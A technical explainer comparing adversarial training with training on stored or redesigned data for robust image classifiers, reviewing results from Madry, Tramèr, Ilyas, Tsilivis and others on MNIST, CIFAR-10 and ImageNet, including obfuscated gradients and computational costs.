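A small change in the model's parameters θ may slightly shift the worst alteration of an input, but near a maximum that shift has no first-order effect on the loss. Madry and colleagues used this result, Danskin's theorem, in 2017 to justify training networks on attacked inputs. The engineer computes the attack, then takes a gradient step on the attacked input as if it were ordinary data.

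In the two-feature example, let the input be (1, 0.3), of class +1, and the current weights (1, 0.5). With a budget of 0.4, the worst attack moves the input to (0.6, −0.1) and lowers its score from 1.15 to 0.55. At the moved input, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is (−0.22, +0.04). Differentiating the formula for the worst loss gives the same gradient. A gradient descent step therefore raises the first weight and lowers the second, whereas a step on the original input would have raised both.

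The theorem needs more care when several attacks are tied for worst, as they are when the second weight is exactly 0. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the second feature unchanged, and an ordinary training step on the resulting data raises the second weight, even though this increases the attacked loss. Recomputing the attacks as the weights change soon corrects the error, as in the two-feature example, but reusing stored ones does not. For neural networks, gradient attacks may also miss the worst alteration, and the theorem does not apply to any other.

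Fixed augmentation takes the same kind of step, but on attacks computed for a reference model. If training starts from that reference model and uses only the attacked copies, its first step is identical to a step of adversarial training on the same batch. After that, the two procedures diverge. Every stored alteration is one that the attacker could have chosen, so for any parameters θ

loss on the stored data ≤ attacked loss

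The two sides are equal at the reference model if the stored attacks are the worst ones, but the gap can grow as θ moves away. Fixed augmentation therefore minimises a lower bound on the attacked loss, and training can lower this bound while the attacked loss rises, as happened with the stored attacks in the two-feature example. The augmented loss is still a lower bound when the data include the original images or several attacks per image, because the average loss over permitted alterations is never larger than the worst-case loss.

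The least favourable pair is the stored dataset with the highest possible minimum loss, and if every score function is allowed, that minimum equals the lowest attacked loss. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* adds that the pair for a given loss is a worst-case attack on every model that minimises the attacked version of that loss. The paper suggests this may be why attacks made for one network often work on another. The result also gives some support to the idea of a stored dataset that does not go out of date, but the paper describes computing such attacks as an open problem.

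### What repeated attacks and updates converge to

If the loss is convex in the parameters, the attacked loss is too, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Gradient steps with exact attacks and suitably shrinking step sizes then approach the lowest attacked loss. This standard result covers linear models with the logistic loss, but it requires frequent updates to the attack. If the model is instead refitted completely before each update, as in the procedure Balcan and colleagues studied, training can cycle even for linear models.

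Meunier and colleagues, in their work on mixed equilibria, prove a convergence rate for a different problem. The engineer has L fixed classifiers and adjusts only the probabilities with which to use them. In each of T rounds, a procedure finds an attack on the current mixture that is accurate to within δ, and the engineer then adjusts the probabilities. If the loss never exceeds M, the best mixture found is within

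2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the optimum. With four classifiers, a maximum loss of 1 and exact attacks, 10,000 rounds guarantee an excess of at most 0.04. The proof assumes the attack procedure, although finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. When Meunier and colleagues train the networks themselves as well as the probabilities, they call their algorithm a heuristic.

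Neither guarantee extends to the usual adversarial training of a single neural network. The loss is not convex in the network's parameters, the attacks are approximate, and the best equilibrium may require a mixture that one network cannot represent. Frank and Niles-Weed see promise in methods that update the model and the attacks together, so that each attack continues from the previous one instead of starting again. Such a method would be a compromise between storing attacks and fully recomputing them, because the data would carry over between steps but still change in response to the model.

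## Ordinary training on data built to give robustness

Without changing the training procedure, an engineer can move the training examples, remove some of them or redesign them. Moving them to the least favourable pair follows Dohmatob's advice most literally, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* includes an algorithm for the main step.

### Matching examples from two classes

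The algorithm takes a sample from each class and draws a line between every two examples of different classes that conflict. It then finds a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines in which no example appears twice. Suppose u₁ of the n₁ examples from the first class and u₂ of the n₂ examples from the second remain unmatched. The estimate of D, the share of each class that the attacker cannot pair off, is then

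½ (u₁/n₁ + u₂/n₂)

In the six-point example, with lines joining inputs up to 2ε apart, one example in three stays unmatched on each side, and the estimate is 1/3, which is correct. The engineer would create the augmented data by moving both inputs in each matched pair to their midpoint.

Harel and Mannor designed the algorithm in *The Perturbed Variation* (2012) to test whether two samples come from similar distributions, and Dohmatob adapted it. The algorithm is fast. With n examples per class and an average of k lines per example, it computes n² distances and then takes at most about k·n·√n steps to do the matching. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so comparing two classes requires 25 million distances and, with 100 lines per image, at most about 35 million matching steps.

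The algorithm's result is exact for the sample only if both classes have the same number of examples. In the earlier example with three point masses in class A and two in class B, the matching leaves one class A point unmatched, so the algorithm returns 1/6, although the true D is 0. Dohmatob also states the problem as a linear program with weights, which can split examples and gives the right answer.

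Examples are much harder to get than computing time. Harel and Mannor prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on how many small boxes it takes to cover the data. If the data fill a cube with sides of length 1, and two examples match when no feature differs by more than 0.1, covering the cube takes 10^d boxes for d features. To guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 15,000 examples per class with two features and about 1.4 trillion with ten.

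Those numbers are sufficient, though fewer examples might do. Harel and Mannor also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the data. In their example, both classes have the same uniform distribution on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, so D is 0 and no classifier can do better than guessing. With 100 features and a matching distance of 0.5, their theorem implies that, with a probability of at least 99%, even 10^18 examples per class would leave more than half of each class unmatched. The engineer would then calculate a robust Bayes error below 25% when the true value is 50%.

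Repeating the calculation on new samples would not reveal the mistake, because the estimate varies little around an average that can itself be far from the truth. Harel and Mannor show that the estimate stays close to this average whatever the number of features. With 5,000 examples per class, the probability that it lies 0.1 or more from the average is less than 1 in 100,000. For samples of equal size, the average is biased in one direction. D is a maximum over sets of inputs, and sampling noise tends to raise a maximum, so the classes look, on average, at least as separate as they are. The engineer therefore leaves in place many examples that the true least favourable pair would move.

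Harel and Mannor expect fewer examples to suffice when the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension, as photographs may. They also propose a correction based on resampling the data. More recent theory has not solved the problem in general. Kim and Kwon's 2026 guarantee also weakens rapidly as the number of features grows.

### The matching applied to images

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* used such a matching to judge how well adversarial training works. It matched 2,000 training images from class 3 with 2,000 from class 7, and it also adversarially trained networks to tell the two classes apart against an attacker limited by Euclidean distance. The attacks used in training and testing took at least 10 gradient steps.

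| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without attack | Euclidean budget beyond which training failed to converge | The same length spread evenly over all pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 3.8 | 0.14 each |
| Fashion-MNIST | Three-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 4.8 | 0.17 each |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 | 0.03 each |

Training converged below these budgets, but the networks' robust error was higher than the matching bound. The gap grew with the budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the failures at higher budgets to a large fraction of the attacked images lying close to the decision boundary.

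An attacker needs a much larger Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to make the two classes indistinguishable and so reduce every classifier to guessing. Yet adversarial training broke down at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on either of the others, so the bound does not predict the budget at which adversarial training will stop working.

The true gap may be wider than the measured one for the images in the experiment, since a stronger attack could raise the networks' error. It may be narrower for new images from the same source, because a matching of 2,000 images per class tends to underestimate the robust Bayes error. Either way, there was a lot of room for a better training method. The experiment did not test whether augmentation could close the gap, because it used the matching only to compute the bound and did not train any network on the midpoints.

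Such a network would have received every midpoint twice, once with each label. This kind of tie led to non-robust classifiers in the six-point example, and removing examples avoids it.

### Removing conflicting examples

Dohmatob cites *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) as a precedent for "adversarial data-augmentation". Its method, adversarial pruning, draws the same lines between conflicting examples, removes as few examples as possible so that no lines remain, and fits an ordinary classifier to the rest without adding any attacked examples.

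The engineer has to remove two of the six points, either 1 and 6 or 1 and 4.5. Removing 1 and 6 leaves class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 4.5 and 9, so a nearest-neighbour rule places its threshold at 3.25. Removing 1 and 4.5 puts the threshold at 7.5. Both thresholds have the minimum robust error on the original six points, which is 1/3.

For any two-class dataset, ordinary nearest-neighbour classification on the pruned data reaches the lowest possible robust error on the original training examples. After pruning, any two remaining examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the nearest-neighbour rule is perfectly robust on them and can fail only on the removed examples. By the König–Egerváry theorem, no classifier can fail on fewer examples than were removed. Training on the midpoints does not guarantee the lowest robust error.

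For two classes, the engineer can use a maximum matching to find the smallest set of examples to remove. With three or more, finding that set is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Yang and colleagues argue that pruning approximates the best robust classifier for the whole distribution. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that pruned nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers approach that optimum as the sample grows.

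Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets, including medical records and pairs of image classes reduced to 25 features. They measured how far an attacker had to move a correctly classified test input to change its label, and averaged this distance over 100 inputs. They then divided that average by the same average for an undefended classifier, so a ratio above 1 means the defence helped.

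Their comparison method is called adversarial training, but it is fixed augmentation. It attacks each training example once, with moves of at most 0.3, adds the attacked copies to the dataset and retrains.

| Classifier | Fixed augmentation: median ratio (range) | Datasets on which it made the classifier less robust | Pruning: median ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.83 (0.61–1.05) | 8 of 9 | 2.59 (1.19–4.69) |
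| Three nearest neighbours | 0.88 (0.68–1.06) | 8 of 9 | 1.75 (1.13–3.31) |
| Decision tree | 1.11 (0.85–2.36) | 3 of 9 | 2.37 (1.19–4.51) |
| Random forest | 1.03 (0.87–1.19) | 3 of 9 | 1.77 (1.04–3.59) |

Pruning had the higher ratio in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The work Dohmatob cites to support augmentation therefore contains evidence against the most literal form of augmentation, at least for these classifiers.

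The six points show how fixed augmentation can harm a nearest-neighbour rule. Before augmentation, the class B input at 1 is 0.5 from the boundary on either side. The smallest successful attacks on the class A inputs at 0 and 2 move them just across those boundaries, to 0.51 and 1.49. If the engineer stores both attacked copies as class A, the boundaries around the input at 1 move in to about 0.75 and 1.25, so an attacker needs to move that input only about half as far.

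For trees, Yang and colleagues also compared pruning with robust splitting, a training method by Chen and colleagues (2019) that accounts for the attacker when choosing each split. Pruning had the higher ratio in 13 of 18 comparisons, but robust splitting was much better on a few datasets. On MNIST digits 1 and 7, for example, its ratio for a single tree was 3.97, against 1.32 for pruning. So for some models, changing the data can compete with a training procedure that accounts for the attacker.

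The results for single trees and the nearest-neighbour rule are unusually secure because the attack on them finds the closest successful alteration, so no later attack can overturn them. But the ratio covers only inputs that the classifier gets right, so it does not reflect any accuracy lost through pruning. Yang and colleagues judged the balance between robustness and accuracy to be good at a separation radius of 0.3, the value used in these tests.

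Pruning does little for neural networks on the usual image benchmarks, because almost no images there conflict at the usual budgets. Pruning would leave CIFAR-10 unchanged, and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave no robustness. A nearest-neighbour rule by construction extends each example's label to the space around it, but ordinary training does not force a network to do so.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

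Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried to build a dataset on which ordinary training would produce a robust network. They started from the idea that images contain two kinds of useful feature. A robust feature still points to the correct class after an attack, while an attacker can reverse a non-robust feature, like the second one in the two-feature example. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both lower the loss. If a dataset contained only robust features, ordinary training should give a robust classifier.

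The robust features of a photograph are hard to list directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to isolate them. They worked with the network's representation of an image, which is the list of numbers from which it computes its final answer. For each training image x, they chose a starting image at random, independently of the label of x, and used gradient descent to change its pixels until its representation was close to that of x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. Patterns that have little effect on the representation should come from the starting image and so be unrelated to the label.

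The two-feature example shows why this could work better than storing attacks. The optimal robust classifier in that example uses only the first feature. The procedure copies the first feature from x and leaves the second as it was in the random starting input, so the second feature no longer carries information about the class. A linear discriminant fitted to these data gives the second feature zero weight and reaches the lowest robust error, 27.4%. Storing gradient-sign attacks on the same robust classifier led to a robust error of 59.5%.

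On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on the new dataset gave good accuracy on the original test images, with and without an attack. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. Training on it gave good accuracy without an attack but almost no robustness. The results also held for networks with a different architecture from the one that supplied the representations, so the datasets did not simply encode one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a model's vulnerability comes partly from its training data and not only from the training procedure.

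Even if the conclusion is right, the method cannot replace adversarial training, because its first step is to train a network adversarially. At most, engineers could use one robust network to build training data for many others. The networks trained this way were also less accurate than the original robust network.

### Datasets optimised against an attacker

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, removed the need for a robust network by optimising the dataset directly. Their method relies on kernel regression, which predicts the label of an image x from its similarity to every training image:

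f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

Here X contains the training images, Y contains their labels, and K gives the similarity between images. Tsilivis and colleagues measured similarity with the neural tangent kernel because, with that choice, the formula approximates the result of training a very wide neural network. The formula expresses the trained classifier directly in terms of the data, so one can calculate how a small change to any training image would affect the classifier's loss.

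Each round of the method has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of original images.
2. Attack them with several gradient steps, using the kernel classifier fitted to the current dataset.
3. Adjust the images and labels in the dataset to lower that classifier's loss on the attacked batch.

The engineer then trains a network on the finished dataset in the ordinary way. Building the dataset, however, requires computing new attacks on the current classifier in every round. The method uses the loop of adversarial training to update the data instead of the model's weights. This is attractive because the engineer would run this loop only once and could then train any number of networks on the dataset.

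The first results looked very good. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.3 per pixel, a kernel classifier fitted to the original images had an accuracy of 98.46% without an attack and 0.07% with one. Optimising 40,000 training images changed these figures to 97.67% and 42.94%. A similar method that did not use attacks during optimisation gave no robustness, so compressing or cleaning up the data was not enough. A small convolutional network trained on an optimised dataset had 97.17% accuracy under an attack of 40 gradient steps, compared with 95.82% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

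Tsilivis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. The network trained on optimised data fell to 0.00% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network kept 88.77%. On CIFAR-10 they also tested a dataset built using Ilyas and colleagues' method. The table gives accuracies at a budget of 8/255, first under an attack of 20 gradient steps and then under AutoAttack.

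| Network | Optimised dataset | Dataset built from a robust network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 67.0% → 0.0% | 52.9% → 0.0% | 31.5% → 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 49.1% → 0.9% | 25.6% → 0.0% | 24.4% → 19.0% |
| VGG11 | 53.2% → 0.3% | 34.6% → 0.4% | 24.9% → 24.1% |
| ResNet20 | 0.2% → 0.0% | 7.4% → 0.0% | 39.2% → 35.4% |

Under the gradient attack, three of the four networks appeared more robust when trained on optimised data than when trained adversarially. Under AutoAttack, adversarial training made all four far more robust than the optimised data did. The adversarially trained networks were not an especially strong baseline, because they were trained without the usual mirrored and cropped images.

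The gradient attack failed because the networks were extremely confident. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the model assigns less probability to the wrong classes. When that probability is close enough to zero, the gradient no longer gives a usable direction, even if a perturbation well within the budget would make the model misclassify the input. Researchers call this an obfuscated gradient.

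The results of the individual attacks in AutoAttack support this explanation. The small convolutional network trained on optimised data still had 66.3% accuracy against a gradient attack on the usual loss. Its accuracy was 0.03% against a random search without gradients, and 0.00% against a gradient attack that uses a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. Its robust error was therefore 100%, and the first attack had missed most of it.

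The course of training supports the same conclusion. When the small network learned from the optimised CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under the gradient attack began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had already reached zero. From then on, the gradients at correctly classified test images shrank towards zero, while the loss on misclassified ones kept rising. In adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups. Tsilivis and colleagues found that optimising the dataset also shrinks the classifier's gradients. Step 3 favours any dataset on which the attack in step 2 fails, even if the attack fails only because it cannot find the right direction in which to change the image.

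Some robustness remained against weaker attackers. With a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, VGG11 trained on optimised data kept 6.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a Euclidean budget of 64/255, it kept 31.4%, compared with 19.9% when trained on the dataset built from a robust network. The other networks mostly kept less.

These experiments may somewhat understate the robustness that the dataset of Ilyas and colleagues gives. Tsilivis and colleagues chose the learning rate and when to stop training by accuracy under a gradient attack. That selects for networks with obfuscated gradients, and another criterion might have left some real robustness. Ilyas and colleagues tested their own models with several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also reports a robust accuracy well above zero after ordinary training on a dataset of robust features. The disagreement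 may not matter much for Dohmatob's advice, since this dataset itself depends on adversarial training.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also suggests a reason cleaning the data may never be enough. Some adversarial examples, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", exploit no pattern in the data and are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. An engineer can remove a misleading pattern from a dataset before training, but a blind spot appears only once a network has been trained, so the engineer has to attack that network to find it.

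More recent work pursues the same goal with much smaller datasets. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, on which a network can be trained quickly in the ordinary way. According to the survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), the adversarial robustness of dataset distillation is still relatively little studied. The survey describes a benchmark in which more distilled images did not always make a model safer. It also describes GUARD, a method that penalises the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes around an image, and reports that it improves robustness with little extra computation.

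*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) and *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) belong to the same line of research, and the subtitle of the second raises the question of whether distilled datasets are "truly robust". That is a fair question about any method of this kind. The networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained had a very flat loss around the images they classified correctly, but AutoAttack found a successful alteration for nearly every one of those images.

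## Image experiments: stored attacks against attacks on the current model

A dataset prepared in advance cannot contain attacks on a network that does not exist yet, so the earliest experiments with attacked training images renewed the attacks during training. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. They considered ordinary augmentation with distorted copies inefficient because the distortions come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has learned. Instead, they mixed a pool of attacked images into the training set and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new attacks.

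On MNIST, a small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%. Networks of the same size had 1.6% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These figures are for unaltered images, so they measure ordinary error, not robustness. The improvement appeared only when Szegedy and colleagues attacked the outputs of each layer and kept a separate pool for each layer.

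*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and used it to attack the current model at every training step, instead of using a stored pool of attacks. Original and attacked images had equal weight in the loss. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, the network's error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

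As a control, they trained two networks on images with random noise, which can be added without a model. One kind of noise moved every pixel up or down by the full budget, and the other moved each pixel by a random amount within the budget. The networks' error rates on attacked images were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with ordinary training. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in a network's score, so training on them does little to prepare the network for changes that all push the score in the same direction.

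One result suggested that the adversarially trained network was less robust than it looked. Its error was 19.6% under attacks computed on the ordinary network, but only 17.9% under attacks computed directly on it. An attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the direct attacks must have missed some weaknesses.

### Fresh attacks that are too weak

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with one-step attacks on the current model. They tried the fast gradient sign method, which moves an image away from its true label, and a variant that moves it towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The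 table shows accuracy when training and testing used the same attack.

| Attack | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

In the first row, the network is more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute the change, and a single gradient step changes images so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. A similar problem arose in the two-feature example, where the stored attacks revealed the label by pushing the weak feature past zero. Here it arose even though the attacks were fresh at every step.

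The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the true label, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks. Withholding the label from the attack may therefore not prevent label leaking.

Attacks with several steps also broke the network in the second row, despite its apparent robustness. At a budget of 16/255, an iterative version of the least-likely-label attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinarily trained network. Under another iterative attack at the same budget, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% compared with 25.9%). Kurakin and colleagues also tried iterative attacks during training, but found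 no benefit.

In one experiment, the network trained only on unaltered images for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of about 150,000 steps, before attacks were added. The shortest delay made no statistically significant difference, but longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly attacked images by up to 4%. The network therefore didn't need attacks from the beginning, and leaving them out at first saves a little computation. The experiment doesn't show how often to renew the attacks afterwards.

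### Attacks from fixed models

Stored attacks have one advantage over fresh ones, which *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) identified. The network being trained cannot weaken them, because they were computed on a different, fixed network. In training against one-step attacks on the current model, the loss on attacked images can fall in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient no longer points in a harmful direction. The second outcome is another case of obfuscated gradients, the problem that AutoAttack exposed in networks trained on optimised datasets.

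Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, the adversarially trained network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, even though the attack still used only one gradient and stayed within the same budget.

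As a remedy, they took some of the attacks from separate networks with fixed weights. For each batch, they randomly chose either the current model or one of two or three fixed networks as the source. They attacked half of the images in each batch. The budget was 16/256, and the last column gives the worst result among 20 combinations of an attack and a network not used in training.

| Network and training | Share of batches with attacks on the current model | Error without attack | Error under a one-step attack on the network itself | Worst error under attacks from other networks |
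|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, fresh attacks only | All | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed models added | 1/3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models added | 1/4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, fresh attacks only | All | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
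| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models added | 1/3 | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For both architectures, training on attacks from fixed models made the network more robust to attackers who could not see it, but less robust to a one-step attack computed on the network itself. When the share of attacks on the current model fell from a third to a quarter, error on the one-step attack rose by 13 percentage points, while error against attackers who could not see the network fell by less than one point. This is close to a test of how much attacks on the current model matter, but the number of fixed models changed at the same time, and the mixed training ran for 280 passes through the data instead of 187.

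The mixture did not help against an attacker who knows the network and takes several steps. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the network trained on fresh one-step attacks alone. They meant to defend against a weaker attacker who does not know the weights, since the owner of a deployed model may be able to keep them secret.

Their theory has the same limit. They prove a bound on the error that a network robust to the stored attacks can have on a future attack. The bound includes a term that measures how differently the two kinds of attack can affect the networks under consideration. This term is small if the future attack also comes from a similar separate network. It can be large for an adaptive attack, which the attacker computes on the finished network to exploit weaknesses the stored attacks missed.

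A 2017 competition provided some evidence from attacks by people who had not designed the defence. The Inception ResNet in the last row of the table came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, averaging 95.3% accuracy under the other teams' attacks. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network had 97.9% accuracy without an attack. The defence that won the final round used a different method and also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some of the attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a defence that altered images at random before passing them to the network of Tramèr and colleagues.

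### How well stored attacks transfer

The advantage of a fixed model depends on whether attacks on it also work against the network in training. Kurakin and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with two ordinarily trained copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of training examples. Of the one-step attacks that fooled one copy, 56% to 58% also fooled the other. The iterative least-likely-label attack fooled the copy it targeted more than 99% of the time, but only 13% to 15% of those successful attacks also fooled the other copy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks fit one network's weights too closely to transfer well.

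The smallest successful attacks transfer even less. Szegedy and colleagues changed MNIST images just enough to fool a small network on every image, and a somewhat wider network misclassified only 6.6% of them. When they attacked the wider network instead, the small one misclassified 20.3%. Making the attack on the reference model as strong as possible, or its changes to the images as small as possible, may therefore make the stored images less useful for training another network.

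The difference is clearest when the network is already fairly robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with images from three sources in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). All attacks used seven gradient steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Network on which the attacker computed the attack | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
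|---|---|
| The network itself | 50.0% |
| A separate copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| A copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |
| No attack | 87.3% |

Images crafted to attack the ordinary network lowered the robust network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, so a low loss on them is a very weak sign of robustness. The ordinary network is the most natural reference model for fixed augmentation, since the engineer has it before any robust network exists.

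Attacks on a robust copy did considerably more damage, so a better reference model would narrow the gap. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transferred much better than attacks on ordinary ones, across a total of 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite for networks trained against one-step attacks, probably because those networks had obfuscated gradients. An engineer could store attacks on a properly robust network, but would first have to train that network adversarially, as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust-feature dataset.

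### Several steps at every update

Mądry and colleagues succeeded in training with iterative attacks where Kurakin and colleagues had not. They used projected gradient descent, which starts each attack from a random point within the budget, takes several gradient steps, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. For training, they replaced every image in every batch with its attacked version.

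To find out whether such attacks come close to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. Worse alterations could still exist, because all these attacks follow gradients and might miss them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured only that other gradient-based attackers would not do much better.

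On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps per attack, their network had 98.8% accuracy without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 steps and started from 20 different points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps per attack in training, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

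These attacks were both fresh and strong. Mądry and colleagues also trained on fresh single-step attacks. At large budgets, this led to label leaking and gave no robustness to projected gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same on MNIST with their own one-step attack. After 100 passes through the data, their network had more than 90% accuracy under the attack used in training, but 18.0% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. At small budgets, one step can be enough because the loss is often nearly linear within the attacker's reach.

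Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. A robust classifier has to keep its label constant around every training image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes than just separating the images does.

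MNIST is an exception, where ordinary training can come close to adversarial training. Over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are pure black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If the classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only that 6%. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to a network trained without attacks, and an iterative attack produced an error of at most 11.4%. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 10.7% under its strongest attack. Gradient attacks work poorly against rounding, so the rounded network's true error may be higher, but most of its protection comes from MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels rather than from a hidden gradient.

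Neither MNIST classifier is robust more broadly. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, both classifiers' accuracy fell to 65%, though rotation alone caused less than 5% error. An engineer who knows the attack in advance can often design a fixed transformation against it, but nobody knows of a similar one for photographs.

None of these image experiments varied how often the engineer renewed the attacks while keeping attack strength, the network and the length of training the same. The closest test is the linear one by Balcan and colleagues, in which even a second gradient step between attacks lowered robust accuracy. Deep networks could be more or less sensitive to such a delay. The transfer results show that attacks on one network can fail against another, but not how quickly a stored attack becomes less effective as a single network changes.

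### What each procedure costs

Most of the work in training a network goes into computing gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each epoch. Adversarial training with k attack steps computes k + 1, using k to alter the image and one to update the weights. Training therefore takes eight times as much computation with the seven steps used on CIFAR-10, and 41 times as much with the 40 steps used on MNIST.

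The table applies this to 50,000 training images and 100 passes through the data.

| Procedure | Training a reference model | Attacks | Training the final model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Fixed augmentation, seven-step attacks replace the originals | 5 million | 0.35 million | 5 million | 10.35 million |
| Fixed augmentation, seven-step attacks added to the originals | 5 million | 0.35 million | 10 million | 15.35 million |
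| Adversarial training, one step | 0 | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Adversarial training, seven steps | 0 | 35 million | 5 million | 40 million |

Generating the stored attacks takes almost no compute, but the engineer has to train two networks. If a suitable reference model already exists, fixed augmentation with replacement takes little more compute than ordinary training. Otherwise it takes about as much as single-step adversarial training and about a quarter as much as seven-step adversarial training. These figures assume that every procedure needs the same number of passes. The mixed training of Tramèr and colleagues took about 50% more passes than training on fresh attacks alone, which they attribute to harder attacked images and smaller batches.

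Their method can reduce the computation needed for attacks. With three fixed models, for example, only every fourth batch requires new attacks on the current model, and the engineer can compute the fixed models' gradients once for the whole training set. The extra passes can cancel out this saving, because one-step attacks on half of the images add only 50% to the computation needed for ordinary training.

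### When attacks make training worse

Adversarial training can also leave a network less robust than ordinary training on unaltered images. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022; ICLR 2023) proves this for linear classifiers trained on few examples. In its setting, the first feature is +s for one class and −s for the other. The remaining features are noise unrelated to the class, and they outnumber the training examples. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than s, so a classifier that uses this feature alone is always right, even under attack.

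Ordinary training doesn't find that classifier, because it can also use the noise to tell the training examples apart. It gives the first feature a weight in proportion to its size, s. Adversarial training with a budget of ε_train moves all training examples towards the boundary, so the first feature shrinks to s − ε_train while the noise remains the same. The classifier then relies less on the first feature and more on the noise. Clarysse and colleagues derive

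robust error = Φ( −(s − ε_train) / φ )

where φ depends on the noise, the sample and the attacker's budget, but not on ε_train. The robust error therefore rises with every increase in the training budget.

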